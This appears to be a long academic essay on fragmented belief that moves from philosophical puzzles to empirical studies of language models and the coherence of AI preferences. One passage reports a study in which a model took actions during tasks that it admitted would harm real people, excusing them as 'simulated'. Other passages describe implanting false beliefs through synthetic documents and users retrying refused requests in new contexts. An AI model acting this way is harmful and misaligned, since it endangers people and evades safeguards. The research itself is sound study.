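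Fleisher argues in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* that even ideally rational agents can sometimes do better if they are fragmented. The paper's main topic is a puzzle about scientific evidence. Physicists knew that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. On the standard Bayesian account, evidence supports a theory if learning it would raise the theory's probability. Einstein was already certain of the orbit, so learning it could not raise the probability of his theory, yet it was excellent evidence for that theory. Fleisher solves the puzzle by applying the Bayesian account to separate compartments of a mind instead of the whole mind.

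Suppose a physicist has a compartment of belief in which the orbit is still an open question and her credence in relativity is 0.1. The orbit is certain if relativity is true and has a probability of 0.05 if it is false. Learning the orbit then raises her credence to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 0.69. A defender of unity could say that she is only supposing she doesn't know the orbit. Fleisher replies that such solutions already rely on something like fragmentation. Even so, a temporary supposition falls far short of a standing division between beliefs that guide action.

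### The author who expects a mistake

Many defenders of fragmentation hold that rationality requires consistency within each fragment but not across fragments. Borgoni, Kindermann and Onofri's *The Fragmented Mind* presents this position and includes a chapter by Borgoni and another by Yalcin on the rationality of fragmented belief. Yalcin's framework leaves the most room for inconsistency between fragments.

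The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, looks like a good case for this position. In Lai's version, Anna writes a history book after years of study and believes every claim in it. Because she knows she is fallible, she also writes in the preface that the book contains at least one false claim. Each belief seems rational, but they can't all be true.

Lai argues that there is no conflict, whether Anna is fragmented or unified. If she is fragmented, the demand for consistency does not apply to her, because it assumes a single body of belief. If she is unified, with perfect access to every claim and its justification, she has no reason to write the preface claim. Lai compares her to the author of a book with only two claims who vividly recalls the justification for both. It would be absurd for that author to add that one of them must be false.

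The argument about a unified Anna fails for books of ordinary length. Suppose her book makes 300 claims, and she is 99 per cent sure of each and treats them as independent. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so she should be about 95 per cent sure that at least one is false. She can reach this conclusion without forgetting anything, and her credences are coherent.

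Lai worries that allowing for evidence Anna has never encountered leads to scepticism, since a thief or an evil demon could always have removed the furniture from a room one has just left. But a 1 per cent doubt about each claim is not scepticism, because Anna can still believe every claim with great confidence. The paradox therefore doesn't show that Anna is fragmented or that consistency is required only within fragments.

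Some philosophers reject the demand for consistency without dividing the mind into fragments. Littlejohn (2024) argues in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?* that it can be rational to believe a set of claims one knows to be inconsistent. Johnston thinks it is often better to reason from inconsistent beliefs than to make them all consistent or use only a consistent subset.

### Evidence that is available for one purpose

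In *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence*, Greco defends a norm that applies within a single purpose. He assumes that a person's evidence is what they know, and argues that people can know something for some purposes and not for others. He takes an example from Jack Marley-Payne of a tennis player who plans her shots to wrong-foot her opponent but describes her tactics falsely. She knows, for the purpose of playing but not for the purpose of talking, that a cross-court shot will work.

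Greco applies this to a juror who correctly concludes from the evidence that the accused is guilty, then finds that other sensible jurors who heard the same evidence disagree. It seems rational for her to suspend judgment, although the evidence still supports her conclusion. But if she ought to believe what her evidence supports, she may end up believing both that the accused is guilty and that she shouldn't believe it, which looks plainly irrational.

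Greco's solution is that the juror does not have all her evidence available for deciding who was at fault. She could correctly say whether the court heard any particular fact, but she can't bring all the facts together to reach a verdict. The evidence she can use for the verdict is thinner and may support suspending judgment. Her evidence for one purpose can never support a claim while also supporting the further claim that this same evidence does not support it, though her evidence for a different purpose can mislead her about what the first evidence supports.

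This partly answers Egan's question about action, because it specifies what evidence the juror's verdict should rest on. But it doesn't settle whether she should have had more evidence available, just as Elga and Rayo's choice rule gives no grounds for criticising a parent who forgets to collect the children.

### Justification inside a fragment

Pillin (2026) holds in *Fragmented Justification* that justification itself can vary from fragment to fragment. Each fragment ranks the possible worlds by how plausible they are, given certain background assumptions. Evidence E justifies a claim A in a fragment if A is true in all the most plausible worlds where E is true. The same evidence can therefore justify A in one fragment and not-A in another.

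Pillin's main example comes from a 2023 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. One model assumes high emissions and predicts that global warming will exceed 2 degrees Celsius this century. Another assumes low emissions and predicts that it won't. Both start from the same record of the past. Pillin argues that the scientists assert both predictions and have equally good reasons for each. In her view, suspending judgment would set the standard for belief too high for climate science, and dropping one prediction would be arbitrary, so the scientists should keep the two predictions in separate fragments.

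The example is weak because the report ties each prediction to an emissions scenario. The natural reading is that warming will exceed 2 degrees if emissions are high and won't if they are very low, and one consistent map can contain both statements. Pillin replies that the scientists do not strictly assert conditionals. But she quotes the report's summary that warming will exceed 2 degrees "unless deep reductions" in emissions occur, which is a conditional. She mentions another case that might be a better example, in which two equally good models assume the same emissions and still disagree. Even then, a scientist could divide her credence between the two models.

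To avoid excusing ordinary mistakes, Pillin treats unity as the default and adds precautionary norms that limit fragmentation within and across fragments. Someone who believes that a seminar is on Tuesday, and also that it isn't, lacks a good reason for one of these beliefs and should revise it. A split is justified only when the conflicting claims are both well supported and the usual remedies fail, so uncertainty alone is not enough.

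She applies the same caution to the preface paradox. If a book claimed only that bananas are good for babies, the author's general fallibility would not justify a preface saying that this was false. Fallibility can justify a preface admitting a mistake only when the book makes many claims. She is right, but probability alone explains why. If Anna is 99 per cent sure of each claim, independently of the others, a mistake becomes more likely than not once the book has 69 claims.

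### Bendaña's dilemma

If consistency is required only within fragments, a person can escape criticism by dividing their beliefs further. Bendaña turns this worry into a dilemma for anyone who believes in norms of rationality. He argues that these norms can't be both impersonal and binding across fragments.

Two friends who disagree about a rail strike are not irrational, but Dana, whose credence in a strike drops when she goes home, seems to be. If an impersonal norm is one that applies to beliefs regardless of whose they are, it can't rule out her two credences without also ruling out the friends'.

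One option is to keep the norms impersonal and apply them only within fragments. The drawback, as Bendaña points out, is that it could then never be irrational for someone's beliefs to be fragmented, however inconsistent the fragments were with one another or however idealised the person. Dana could lose money on every journey between home and office without being irrational. A defender could reply that her losses are a practical misfortune, like a bad memory, but that is hard to accept when she knows about the pattern and could easily fix it.

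Alternatively, a theorist can accept norms that apply across fragments and give up the idea that rationality takes no account of persons. The theorist then has to say which fragments belong to the same person. Egan notes that this can be difficult, and imagines science-fiction cases in which one agent might control a body by day and another by night.

The second drawback seems smaller. Ordinary decision theory already refers to a person, since its rule is that people should act on their own credences and values. Dana, unlike the two friends, also bears all the losses herself. On this view, the pressure towards consistency depends on how many decisions and consequences the fragments share, so it is strong for Dana and weak for the driver with two city maps.

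### Whether merging is worth the cost

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* treats thinking as an act with an expected utility, and merging can be treated the same way. Recall Tom, who believes at work that a wedding is on Saturday and at home that it is on Sunday. Suppose he is unaware of the conflict but suspects he may have heard two different dates. Comparing what he believes in the two places would take time and trouble equivalent to 2 units of utility. The probability of a conflict is 0.1, and he would lose 50 units by leaving one unresolved.

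Leaving it alone has an expected cost of 0.1 × 50 = 5, so merging saves him 3 on average. If the probability were 0.02, the expected cost would be only 1, and he should not bother. He breaks even when the probability times 50 equals 2, which is at 0.04. In general, merging pays when

probability of a conflict × cost of leaving it > cost of merging.

This assumes that merging always finds and fixes the conflict, but people overlook conflicts and sometimes keep the wrong belief. If merging prevents the loss only 60 per cent of the time, the break-even probability rises to 2/(50 × 0.6), or about 0.067.

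| Probability of a conflict | Expected cost of leaving it | Net gain if merging always works | Net gain if it works 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | −1 | −1.4 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

The stakes of a conflict matter as much as its probability. Johnston imagines forming inconsistent beliefs about welding during a lecture and never thinking about welding again. The conflict is certain, but it will do her no harm, so she should ignore it. Other conflicts have to be resolved by a deadline, such as the day Tom books his hotel.

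Merging can also do harm. If Tom had kept the colleague's date apart because the colleague is unreliable, merging without weighing the sources could spread an error that had affected only a few of his decisions. He should count that risk among the disadvantages of merging.

Tom also has to estimate the probability of a conflict, which takes effort too. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the probability is 0.1 or 0.02. If he merges without finding out, he gains 3 in the first case and loses 1 in the second, an average gain of 1. If he finds out first, he can merge only in the first case, for an average gain of 1.5. Finding out is therefore worth at most 0.5. He could then ask whether that figure is worth estimating, and so on without end. But he has less to gain from this second question than from the first, so he can reasonably stop there and act.

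A more serious problem is that the estimated chance of a conflict comes from the active fragment. At work, Tom may be so sure of Saturday that he sees no chance of a conflict, and under the rule he then wouldn't check. The rule helps only if the fragment guiding him includes some suspicion. For conflicts he doesn't suspect, he needs a habit, such as checking the date before he books anything expensive.

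### Once a conflict comes to light

Egan thinks it is very bad to respond to a contradiction by inferring everything from it, and pretty good to compare the evidence for the two beliefs and remove the one with less support. He adds that some ways of doing this are better than others, and that philosophers have yet to find systematic principles for it.

Suppose a colleague told Tom that the wedding is on Saturday, but the invitation gives the date as Sunday. It must be on one of those days, and at first he had no reason to favour either. The colleague's remark alone would support a credence of 0.8 in Saturday (odds of 4:1), and the invitation alone would support a credence of 0.9 in Sunday (9:1). The invitation is better evidence, so he should give up his belief in Saturday.

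He should take the colleague's remark into account, though. If the two sources are independent, the combined odds are 9:4 for Sunday, or a credence of about 69 per cent, which gives him good reason to ring the couple. If he merely deleted the Saturday belief, he would still be 90 per cent sure of Sunday, which is too confident. If the colleague had only misread the same invitation, the remark would add no evidence and 90 per cent would be right.

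Next, he has to correct the belief in both places. He also has to trace what he inferred from it, a step people often skip. At work he booked a train for Saturday morning, and he may have arranged for someone to cover a meeting. He should reconsider each decision that depended on the Saturday date, but not those he has other reasons for, such as buying a suit.

Removing the weaker belief is not always right. When Lewis merged his maps of Princeton, he had to give up both of his beliefs about directions. Sometimes neither side is clearly better supported. Pillin argues that no single rule for combining fragments suits every case, and that in some cases there is no sensible way to combine them. One option is to keep only what the fragments agree on. For example, all the climate scenarios she discusses include continued warming until at least the middle of the century.

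Pillin argues that when someone has to choose between the fragments, the choice depends partly on how bad each mistake would be. Tom can act sensibly without settling on a date. If missing the wedding would be far worse than paying for an extra night, he can travel on Saturday and book the hotel for both nights.

### Why new information need not go everywhere

A simple way to prevent such conflicts would be to update every fragment with everything one learns. Egan doubts that people do this. If they did, it would be hard to explain how they became fragmented. Lucille presumably learned the name "Gretl" from the film, yet the information did not become available for every purpose.

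Uniform updating would also tend to erase the differences between fragments. Suppose Dana hears a report that is nine times as likely if there will be a strike as if there won't. Her credence at the office rises from 0.7 to about 0.95, and her credence at home from 0.4 to about 0.86. The gap shrinks from 0.3 to about 0.1, and a few more such reports would nearly close it. Since many people stay divided for years, much of what they learn must update only some of their fragments.

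It is also unclear whether a person's fragments should update uniformly. Ruth believes whatever her neighbour tells her, so uniform updating would spread his mistakes to all her decisions. Logical truths can't mislead anyone, however widely they spread. Elga and Rayo's requirement that logical information reach every row of the access table is therefore demanding, but it doesn't expose people to new errors. Before spreading a neighbour's remark that widely, a person has to judge how reliable he is.

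## Measurements of context-dependent belief in language models

Nobody can check which of Dana's fragments a report about a strike has reached. Language models, which are programs trained to predict text, are easier to study because researchers can choose what a model reads and return it to the same starting state before each question.

### What could count as a model's belief

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Most researchers who measure them avoid the dispute by treating a belief as a pattern in what a model does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. This resembles the best-interpretation approach that Egan describes, and it doesn't require anything in the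 program to look like a stored sentence. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) similarly uses "belief" and "preference" only as labels for measured behaviour and internal states.

We also have to decide whether a belief belongs to the model itself or only to the model in one conversation. A model's answers depend on its weights, which are numbers set in training, and on its context, which is the text of the current conversation. A belief that comes from the weights can appear in any conversation, but one that comes from the context normally ends with that conversation. If a model gives contradictory answers in two conversations, its weights may contain two conflicting bodies of information, or the two users may have told it different things. Only the first would mean that the model itself is fragmented.

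Contradictory answers can have causes other than fragmented belief. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different tries. A model's answer may also change with wording that doesn't affect the meaning of the question. And if the new context contains evidence, even a model with one consistent set of beliefs can change its answer.

### Facts that a model can recall in one direction

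Berglund and colleagues (2023) reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail when a question runs from B to A, and called this the reversal curse. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that may know Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to answer which band played its first gig there. Jack had the same trouble with his neighbour's name and flat.

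The likely cause is the order of the training text. These models learn by predicting each word from the words before it, so a sentence that begins with "Oasis" trains them to predict the club from the band but not the reverse. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments that support this explanation and rule out a failure to understand inverse relations as the cause. When the training text contained both orders, accuracy was nearly identical in both directions.

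Models trained on both orders may have two records of each fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods in which a model fills in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one. These methods improved reversed answers only when they made the model practise predicting the thing the original sentence began with. Even then, the model's internal states looked more like two separate entries than one fact that it could use both ways. Another fix adds training sentences called identity bridges. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that, in one test, this raised accuracy on reversed questions to at most 50 per cent. The models learned the shortcut of repeating the name in the question, such as answering "Bob" when asked for the wife of Bob, much faster than they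 learned the reversed facts.

Two entries for one fact are separate stores in a minimal sense. But they agree, and neither covers anything beyond that fact, so they aren't fragments like Lewis's two maps.

Calderon and colleagues tested how often language models fail to answer factual questions because they haven't stored the fact, and how often because they can't recall it. They asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, repeating each question eight times. A model counted as having stored a fact if it could supply the missing name when given the passage that led up to it. It counted as knowing the fact only if it could answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction. The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent unless they first wrote out some reasoning.

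A model needed to succeed on only one of two tasks to count as having stored a fact, but on all four questions to count as knowing it, which widens the gap. A model with a 93 per cent chance of passing each question, independently of the others, would pass all four only 75 per cent of the time. Scattered failures could therefore produce much of the gap.

The failures followed a pattern. Models recalled obscure facts much less often than popular ones, though they had stored nearly as many of them. They also did worse on reversed questions, but this disadvantage vanished when they only had to choose the right answer from a list, as with Lucille and "Gretl".

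By thinking before they answered, models recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. These results show one store with uneven access, not several stores. They also support the processing account of limited access, because models often found the answer by doing more computation with the same weights.

### The same content learned several times

In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) deliberately created separate stores. A model reads text as a sequence of numbered tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers created as many as eight copies of the vocabulary, each numbered differently, so that the same English looked like text in several unrelated languages. An ideal learner would notice that the languages share a structure and learn it once.

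Howe and Wingate trained models with between 1.1 million and about a billion weights, and the models mostly learned the same material again for each copy of the vocabulary. Models with more copies learned more slowly. With eight copies, one model of 42 million weights needed five times as many training steps to reach the same error as a model with one vocabulary. Models with more copies also ended with more errors, even after very long training, apparently because the duplicates used up space in the model.

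The models' design did not make the penalty inevitable, since it disappeared when the researchers gave matching tokens identical starting values. They also gave the models passages in two of the vocabularies as a translation exercise. The models quickly learned to translate almost perfectly, but with few copies they still learned the content separately in each vocabulary. With eight copies and a billion weights, translation reduced the duplication only when it made up at least half of the training data. Being able to convert information from one store to another is therefore not enough to merge them.

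In a second experiment, Howe and Wingate presented the same facts about 15,000 invented people in two forms, short biographies and questions with answers. They then tested how well models with 35 million weights could complete the biographies.

| Training text | Biography facts recalled |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Both formats, each with its own vocabulary | 51.5% |
| Both formats, one shared vocabulary | 18.8% |

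Models trained on questions answered nearly all of them correctly, so the question format seems to have displaced the biographies. Separate vocabularies limited this damage, which is a kind of containment, though of competition for space rather than of error.

This result from Howe and Wingate is the clearest evidence of separate stores in language models, but the models were small and the researchers built the separation into the data. In a more natural test, they trained models of up to 620 million weights on English and Chinese Wikipedia. These models shared little between the languages early in training, but Howe and Wingate make no claim about larger models. They also cite work by Goldman and colleagues in which leading models, answering without reasoning first, often failed to recall a fact in one language if Wikipedia contained it only in another.

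The stores in these experiments don't contradict one another, so they match Bendaña and Mandelbaum's thesis of Redundancy but not their thesis of Inconsistency. The experiments also show that fragmentation can require more evidence, which counts of consistency checking leave out. Small fragments may be quick to check, but if each has to learn from its own share of the evidence, eight equal fragments may need up to eight times as much evidence as a single store.

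### Facts that researchers implant

Researchers can directly test how far new information spreads in a model by adding a false fact and seeing which of the model's answers change. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible news to claims that contradict basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two objects would divide the force by eight rather than four.

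The researchers compared three methods. The first put a persuasive description of the false fact in the prompt. The second, called mechanistic editing, altered selected weights. The third trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbooks, written as if the fact were true.

They then tested whether the fact affected tasks that did not mention it. A model that believes people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F should use the higher temperature when it writes code for a smart oven and account for it when it estimates bakeries' maintenance costs. Models given the fact through prompting or through training on documents usually passed these tests. Mechanistic editing often changed the answer to one kind of question but failed to produce a coherent set of related beliefs.

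Models given the fact in a prompt abandoned it when researchers told them to rely on common sense or when a second model argued against it. They had used the fact much as you might go along with talk of the man's gold tooth, and their internal states still differed between this fact and things they had learned in ordinary training. This is acceptance within one context, which doesn't require a second store of beliefs.

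Models trained on invented documents usually defended the claims in them, sometimes with supporting details from the documents, but did so less reliably when the claims were most absurd. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to find what was false in a text that stated it.

This looks like the case of the witness who described two different faces, and it may show that the old law survived in the weights beside the new one. But one coherent set of credences could also explain it. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.6 in the inverse cube law and 0.99 in each of nine other claims in the text. It would use the law when solving problems, because it thinks the law is more likely true than not. A request to find an error is evidence that the text contains one. If the model learns that exactly one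 of the ten claims is false, the relative weight on the law being the false one is 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67, compared with 9 × 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.09 for the other nine claims together. Its credence that the law is false then rises from 0.4 to 0.88.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by asking the model, in each setting, about other things that depend on gravity. Slocum and colleagues found that the implanted law also changed the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. If those estimates went back to normal whenever the model was looking for errors, then changed again with the next physics problem, two pictures of gravity would be the better explanation.

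Later work has tried to make models believe information in a prompt more firmly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that trains models on documents while showing them the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt. The trained models held facts placed there more firmly than ordinary prompted models did. Under repeated challenge, however, they held them less firmly than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

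Whether implanted beliefs spread also depends on which behaviour researchers measure. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that the instilled beliefs, such as that the model is worthless, were still detectable in all 30 combinations of model and setting. Models trained to believe they were worthless were less likely to express a need of their own than models trained to believe they were worthy, by 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points in four sets of tests. But conformity did not change, and models with positive beliefs accepted unfavourable divisions more often, contrary to prediction. The persistence across settings is evidence against beliefs that are accessible in only one setting. The uneven effects on behaviour suggest that the training instilled something less than a full belief about worth.

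### Answers that shift during a conversation

In the next group of experiments, the weights stay the same and only the context grows. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a long task. In one experiment, two models debated moral dilemmas and whether to comply with doubtful requests. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed 54.7 per cent of its stated beliefs and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9 per cent. In another experiment, models read up to 80,000 words of political writing and answered 51 questions about policy. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its answers, generally towards the politics of the texts it had read.

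Chance could account for some of this. If a model gives one of two answers with probability p each time, two independent answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50 per cent for an evenly split model and 18 per cent for one that gives the same answer nine times in ten. On the political questions, though, GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent of its answers after researching them on the web, so those answers were not very random. The debate questions may have been less stable, because the researchers chose doubtful requests that one model had accepted and the other had refused.

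Changing one's mind in a debate can also be reasonable, since the other side may have good arguments. The changes in the reading experiment are harder to defend on these grounds. For a selection of conservative texts and questions, Geng and colleagues blanked out between 10 and 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question. Grok 4 changed 90 per cent of its answers after reading the full text, and still changed between 83 and 90 per cent with those sentences removed. The changes seem to come mostly from the general slant of the text, which makes them sensitivity to context more than a response to evidence, although a book may support a policy without mentioning it.

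Neither experiment shows that the models switched to a separate body of belief. That would require their new answers to be consistent with one another and to return whenever a similar context did. Geng and colleagues also tested behaviour by giving models tools whose use implied a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant. After a debate, GPT-5 changed 40.6 per cent of its actions and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 40 per cent, which was a smaller share than of its statements for GPT-5 but a larger one for Claude.

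Context can change a model's answers even when it contains no relevant information. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, put 100 statements at the start of a prompt and then asked 21 models whether a true statement was true, false or neither. When the 100 statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates," the models typically stopped endorsing about half of the true statements about cities that they had endorsed before. Statements from well-known fiction had less effect, typically causing losses of 17 to 27 per cent.

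Norminsk has no bearing on whether Surat is in India, so the models were not updating on evidence. The most likely explanation is that a page of nonsense made "neither" look like the expected answer. The researchers also measured a much smaller loss, below 8 per cent, with probes, which are simple programs that estimate from a model's internal states whether it treats a statement as true. But for that test they changed the labels used to train the probe and left the prompt unchanged, so it does not show that the models kept their beliefs internally while giving different answers.

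### How well a model's beliefs support one another

A model can seem equally sure of two beliefs when we ask about each alone, even if one of them conflicts with something else it finds plausible. For example, it might be equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also take seriously the idea that Oslo is in Sweden. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure this difference with graded belief stability. They estimate how probable a belief is given each of the other statements that the model doesn't reject. The belief's stability is the proportion of these statements that leave its probability above a threshold for belief. If 35 out of 40 do, the stability is 0.875.

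The study covers 12 models with between 3 and 72 billion weights, and three subjects. Average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words. The researchers also paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stabilities and challenged the models about both. On average, the less stable belief changed more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11.

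They also checked whether the probabilities were consistent with each other. For two statements P and x, the probabilities of P, of x and of "given x, P" have to satisfy certain inequalities. At most 0.21 per cent of pairs satisfied them exactly, but the typical adjustment needed to make a pair do so was small, between 1.5 and 6.2 percentage points for each probability.

This near-coherence is weaker evidence for a single body of belief than it appears. Testing beliefs in pairs would have missed Lewis's contradiction about Princeton. The researchers also trained their probes on correctly labelled examples, which may account for some of the coherence. And they probed each statement in a neutral setting, whereas fragmentation would appear when the setting changed.

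### From stated beliefs to decisions

Smolin and Wilder tested whether one number can predict both what a model states and what it does. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the larger result. For each case, 16 prompts asked for either a probability or a decision that depended on it.

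The researchers assumed that a model has a single degree of belief z in each case, and that for a decision j,

logit Pr(the model acts) = α_j + β_j × logit(z),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The constants α_j and β_j describe how that kind of decision depends on belief, and β_j must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes action more likely. They estimated z from the probability reports alone and predicted the decisions, then did the reverse.

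For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Answers to the single question "how probable is it?" had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. These models also mostly made the same choice when a decision was described in equivalent ways. Suppose a model's credence that a patient has kidney disease is 0.25. It should accept a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not, since the expected gain is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 = 0.25 points. It should also act if told that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or if told to act above 20 per cent. Weaker models were often sensitive to the wording and tended to demand more confidence before betting.

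The researchers also gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one, but this did not noticeably improve the predictions. By the held-out test for adding rows to an access table, the second number is therefore unnecessary, and a unified model is enough for these tasks. But all 16 prompts described the same case and concerned the same unknown, so the experiment did not test a change of context like Lewis's move from the street to the train.

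Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs differed between separate conversations. They had two models reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Since each model's weights and evidence stayed the same, that half is noise, which then became a separate belief in each conversation.

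A gap between belief and action can persist outside such controlled decisions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found for the UK AI Security Institute that a model frequently took an action during a task that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. While working, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people involved were simulated.

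The task and the question may have brought out different information, as the line-up and the sketch did for the witness. Or the model may have had the same information both times, given less weight to harm while it was working, and offered the claim about simulation as an excuse. Egan's worry about letting values vary between rows applies here, because we can't tell from the action alone which explanation is right.

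### What an access table would capture

Some of these findings fit an access table easily.

| Choice condition | Information available to the model |
|---|---|
| A question names the band and asks for the club | Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk |
| A question names the club and asks for the band | Nothing relevant |
| A question names the club and lists several bands | Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk |
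| After training on the false law, a physics problem | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| After the same training, a request to find errors in a text | Gravity does not follow an inverse cube law |

The rows about Oasis describe a regular pattern across thousands of facts, so they can predict answers to new questions. But like Jack's and Lucille's lapses, they concern single facts. The rows about gravity contain a contradiction, and each may settle many further questions, so they are the best candidates for fragments in these studies. However, they come from one model and one false law, and the researchers introduced the conflict.

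Other findings fit the fragmented account badly. In Geng's experiments, persuasion had a greater effect as the conversation grew longer, particularly on what models did. A single set of credences that changes as the context grows describes this better than a long list of rows. A model can also reason its way to different probabilities in different conversations by chance. No row can represent those differences, because nothing about the situation determines which probability will appear.

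The table would not show Howe and Wingate's duplicate stores while their contents agreed, because two records of a fact make the same information available in the same conditions as one. The difference would appear only if researchers corrected the fact in one format and the model kept giving the old answer in the other. The table would then need a new row, and the duplicate would become a source of contradiction.

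## Whether AI systems can stay context-dependent as they grow more capable

When a model gives an old answer in one format and a corrected answer in another, this looks like a defect that better models will outgrow, and one argument in AI safety implies that they must. A system that values the same thing differently in different contexts can lose by doing so, as Dana did when she bought a ticket at her office and sold it for less at home. It can also undo in one context what it did in another. Developers train systems to succeed, customers abandon systems that fail, and a capable system may repair its own faults. On this argument, the differences between contexts should therefore gradually disappear, until the system acts as if it were maximising expected utility with one set of credences and one set of values.

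### What the argument assumes

The argument needs four claims, and a context-dependent system might escape any of them.

| Claim | How the system might escape it |
|---|---|
| Conflicting fragments expose the system to certain losses | It follows a rule that blocks the losses and leaves the conflict alone |
| The system will in fact suffer such losses | Few trades or plans cross from one context to another |
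| Training, competition or the system itself will detect them | Each process examines one task at a time |
| The remedy will be a single body of belief and value | Fixing the one costly conflict takes less work |

Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem proves an agent must act as if it maximises expected utility to avoid losses. Writers often cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which proves that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, but that theorem isn't about losses. Money-pump arguments do describe trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards, but they depend on assumptions that a capable agent might not satisfy.

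Thornley concentrates on the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. Someone offered a Fabergé egg or a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none after the giver adds a dollar to the egg. An indifferent person would take the extra dollar, so this person has a preferential gap. The gap could expose her to a money pump, in which she swaps the egg and the dollar for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone, and ends up a dollar short. She can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. The rule never makes her act against a preference, because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

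This rule would not protect Dana, because her preferences reverse between contexts. At home, she sees keeping the 69p ticket as a loss of 29p and selling it for 41p as a loss of 28p. Both are worse than not buying, which she turned down at the office, so the rule forbids both of her options. The rule also requires a record of past refusals, which a system that starts each conversation afresh doesn't have. Thornley's reply therefore protects a system whose contexts leave some preferences open, but not one whose preferences reverse between contexts.

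Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, also concludes that the argument from exploitation to expected utility fails, although he thinks the way it fails helps us understand how to model advanced AI. Rohin Shah objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function, a view discussed in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A system that favours a policy in news articles and opposes it in school essays could be maximising a function that treats the format as part of the outcome. The argument from exploitation therefore needs a further assumption, that the system doesn't value the context for its own sake.

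*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* defends the prediction differently. It argues that if a machine much cleverer than us made circular choices because avoiding them was too hard to compute, we wouldn't be able to tell, so we may as well treat its preferences as coherent. That might be true of very complicated choices, but anyone can look for context-dependence by asking the same question in two settings.

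Dana's exploiter had to trade with her in both places. A chatbot that writes an article for one person and an essay for another carries no information between the two conversations. But millions of people can easily probe a public system and share what they find, and a user who gets a refusal in one context can ask again in another. The developer, who bears the consequences, can then train the model to refuse that request everywhere, which removes that conflict but may leave others.

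Losses that arise only from the combination of two tasks are also easy to miss, because they lower neither task's score if a developer scores each attempt separately. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes only that there is some pressure towards coherence if a system is at least slightly goal-directed to begin with. The strength of that pressure depends on how often the system's contexts interact.

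### Preferences within and between contexts

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, supply the main evidence that preferences become more coherent with scale. They had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers also swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with mean μ and variance σ², so that

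P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the closer those choices come to following one ranking.

The predictions improved as models grew. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25 per cent that random choices would produce. On open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

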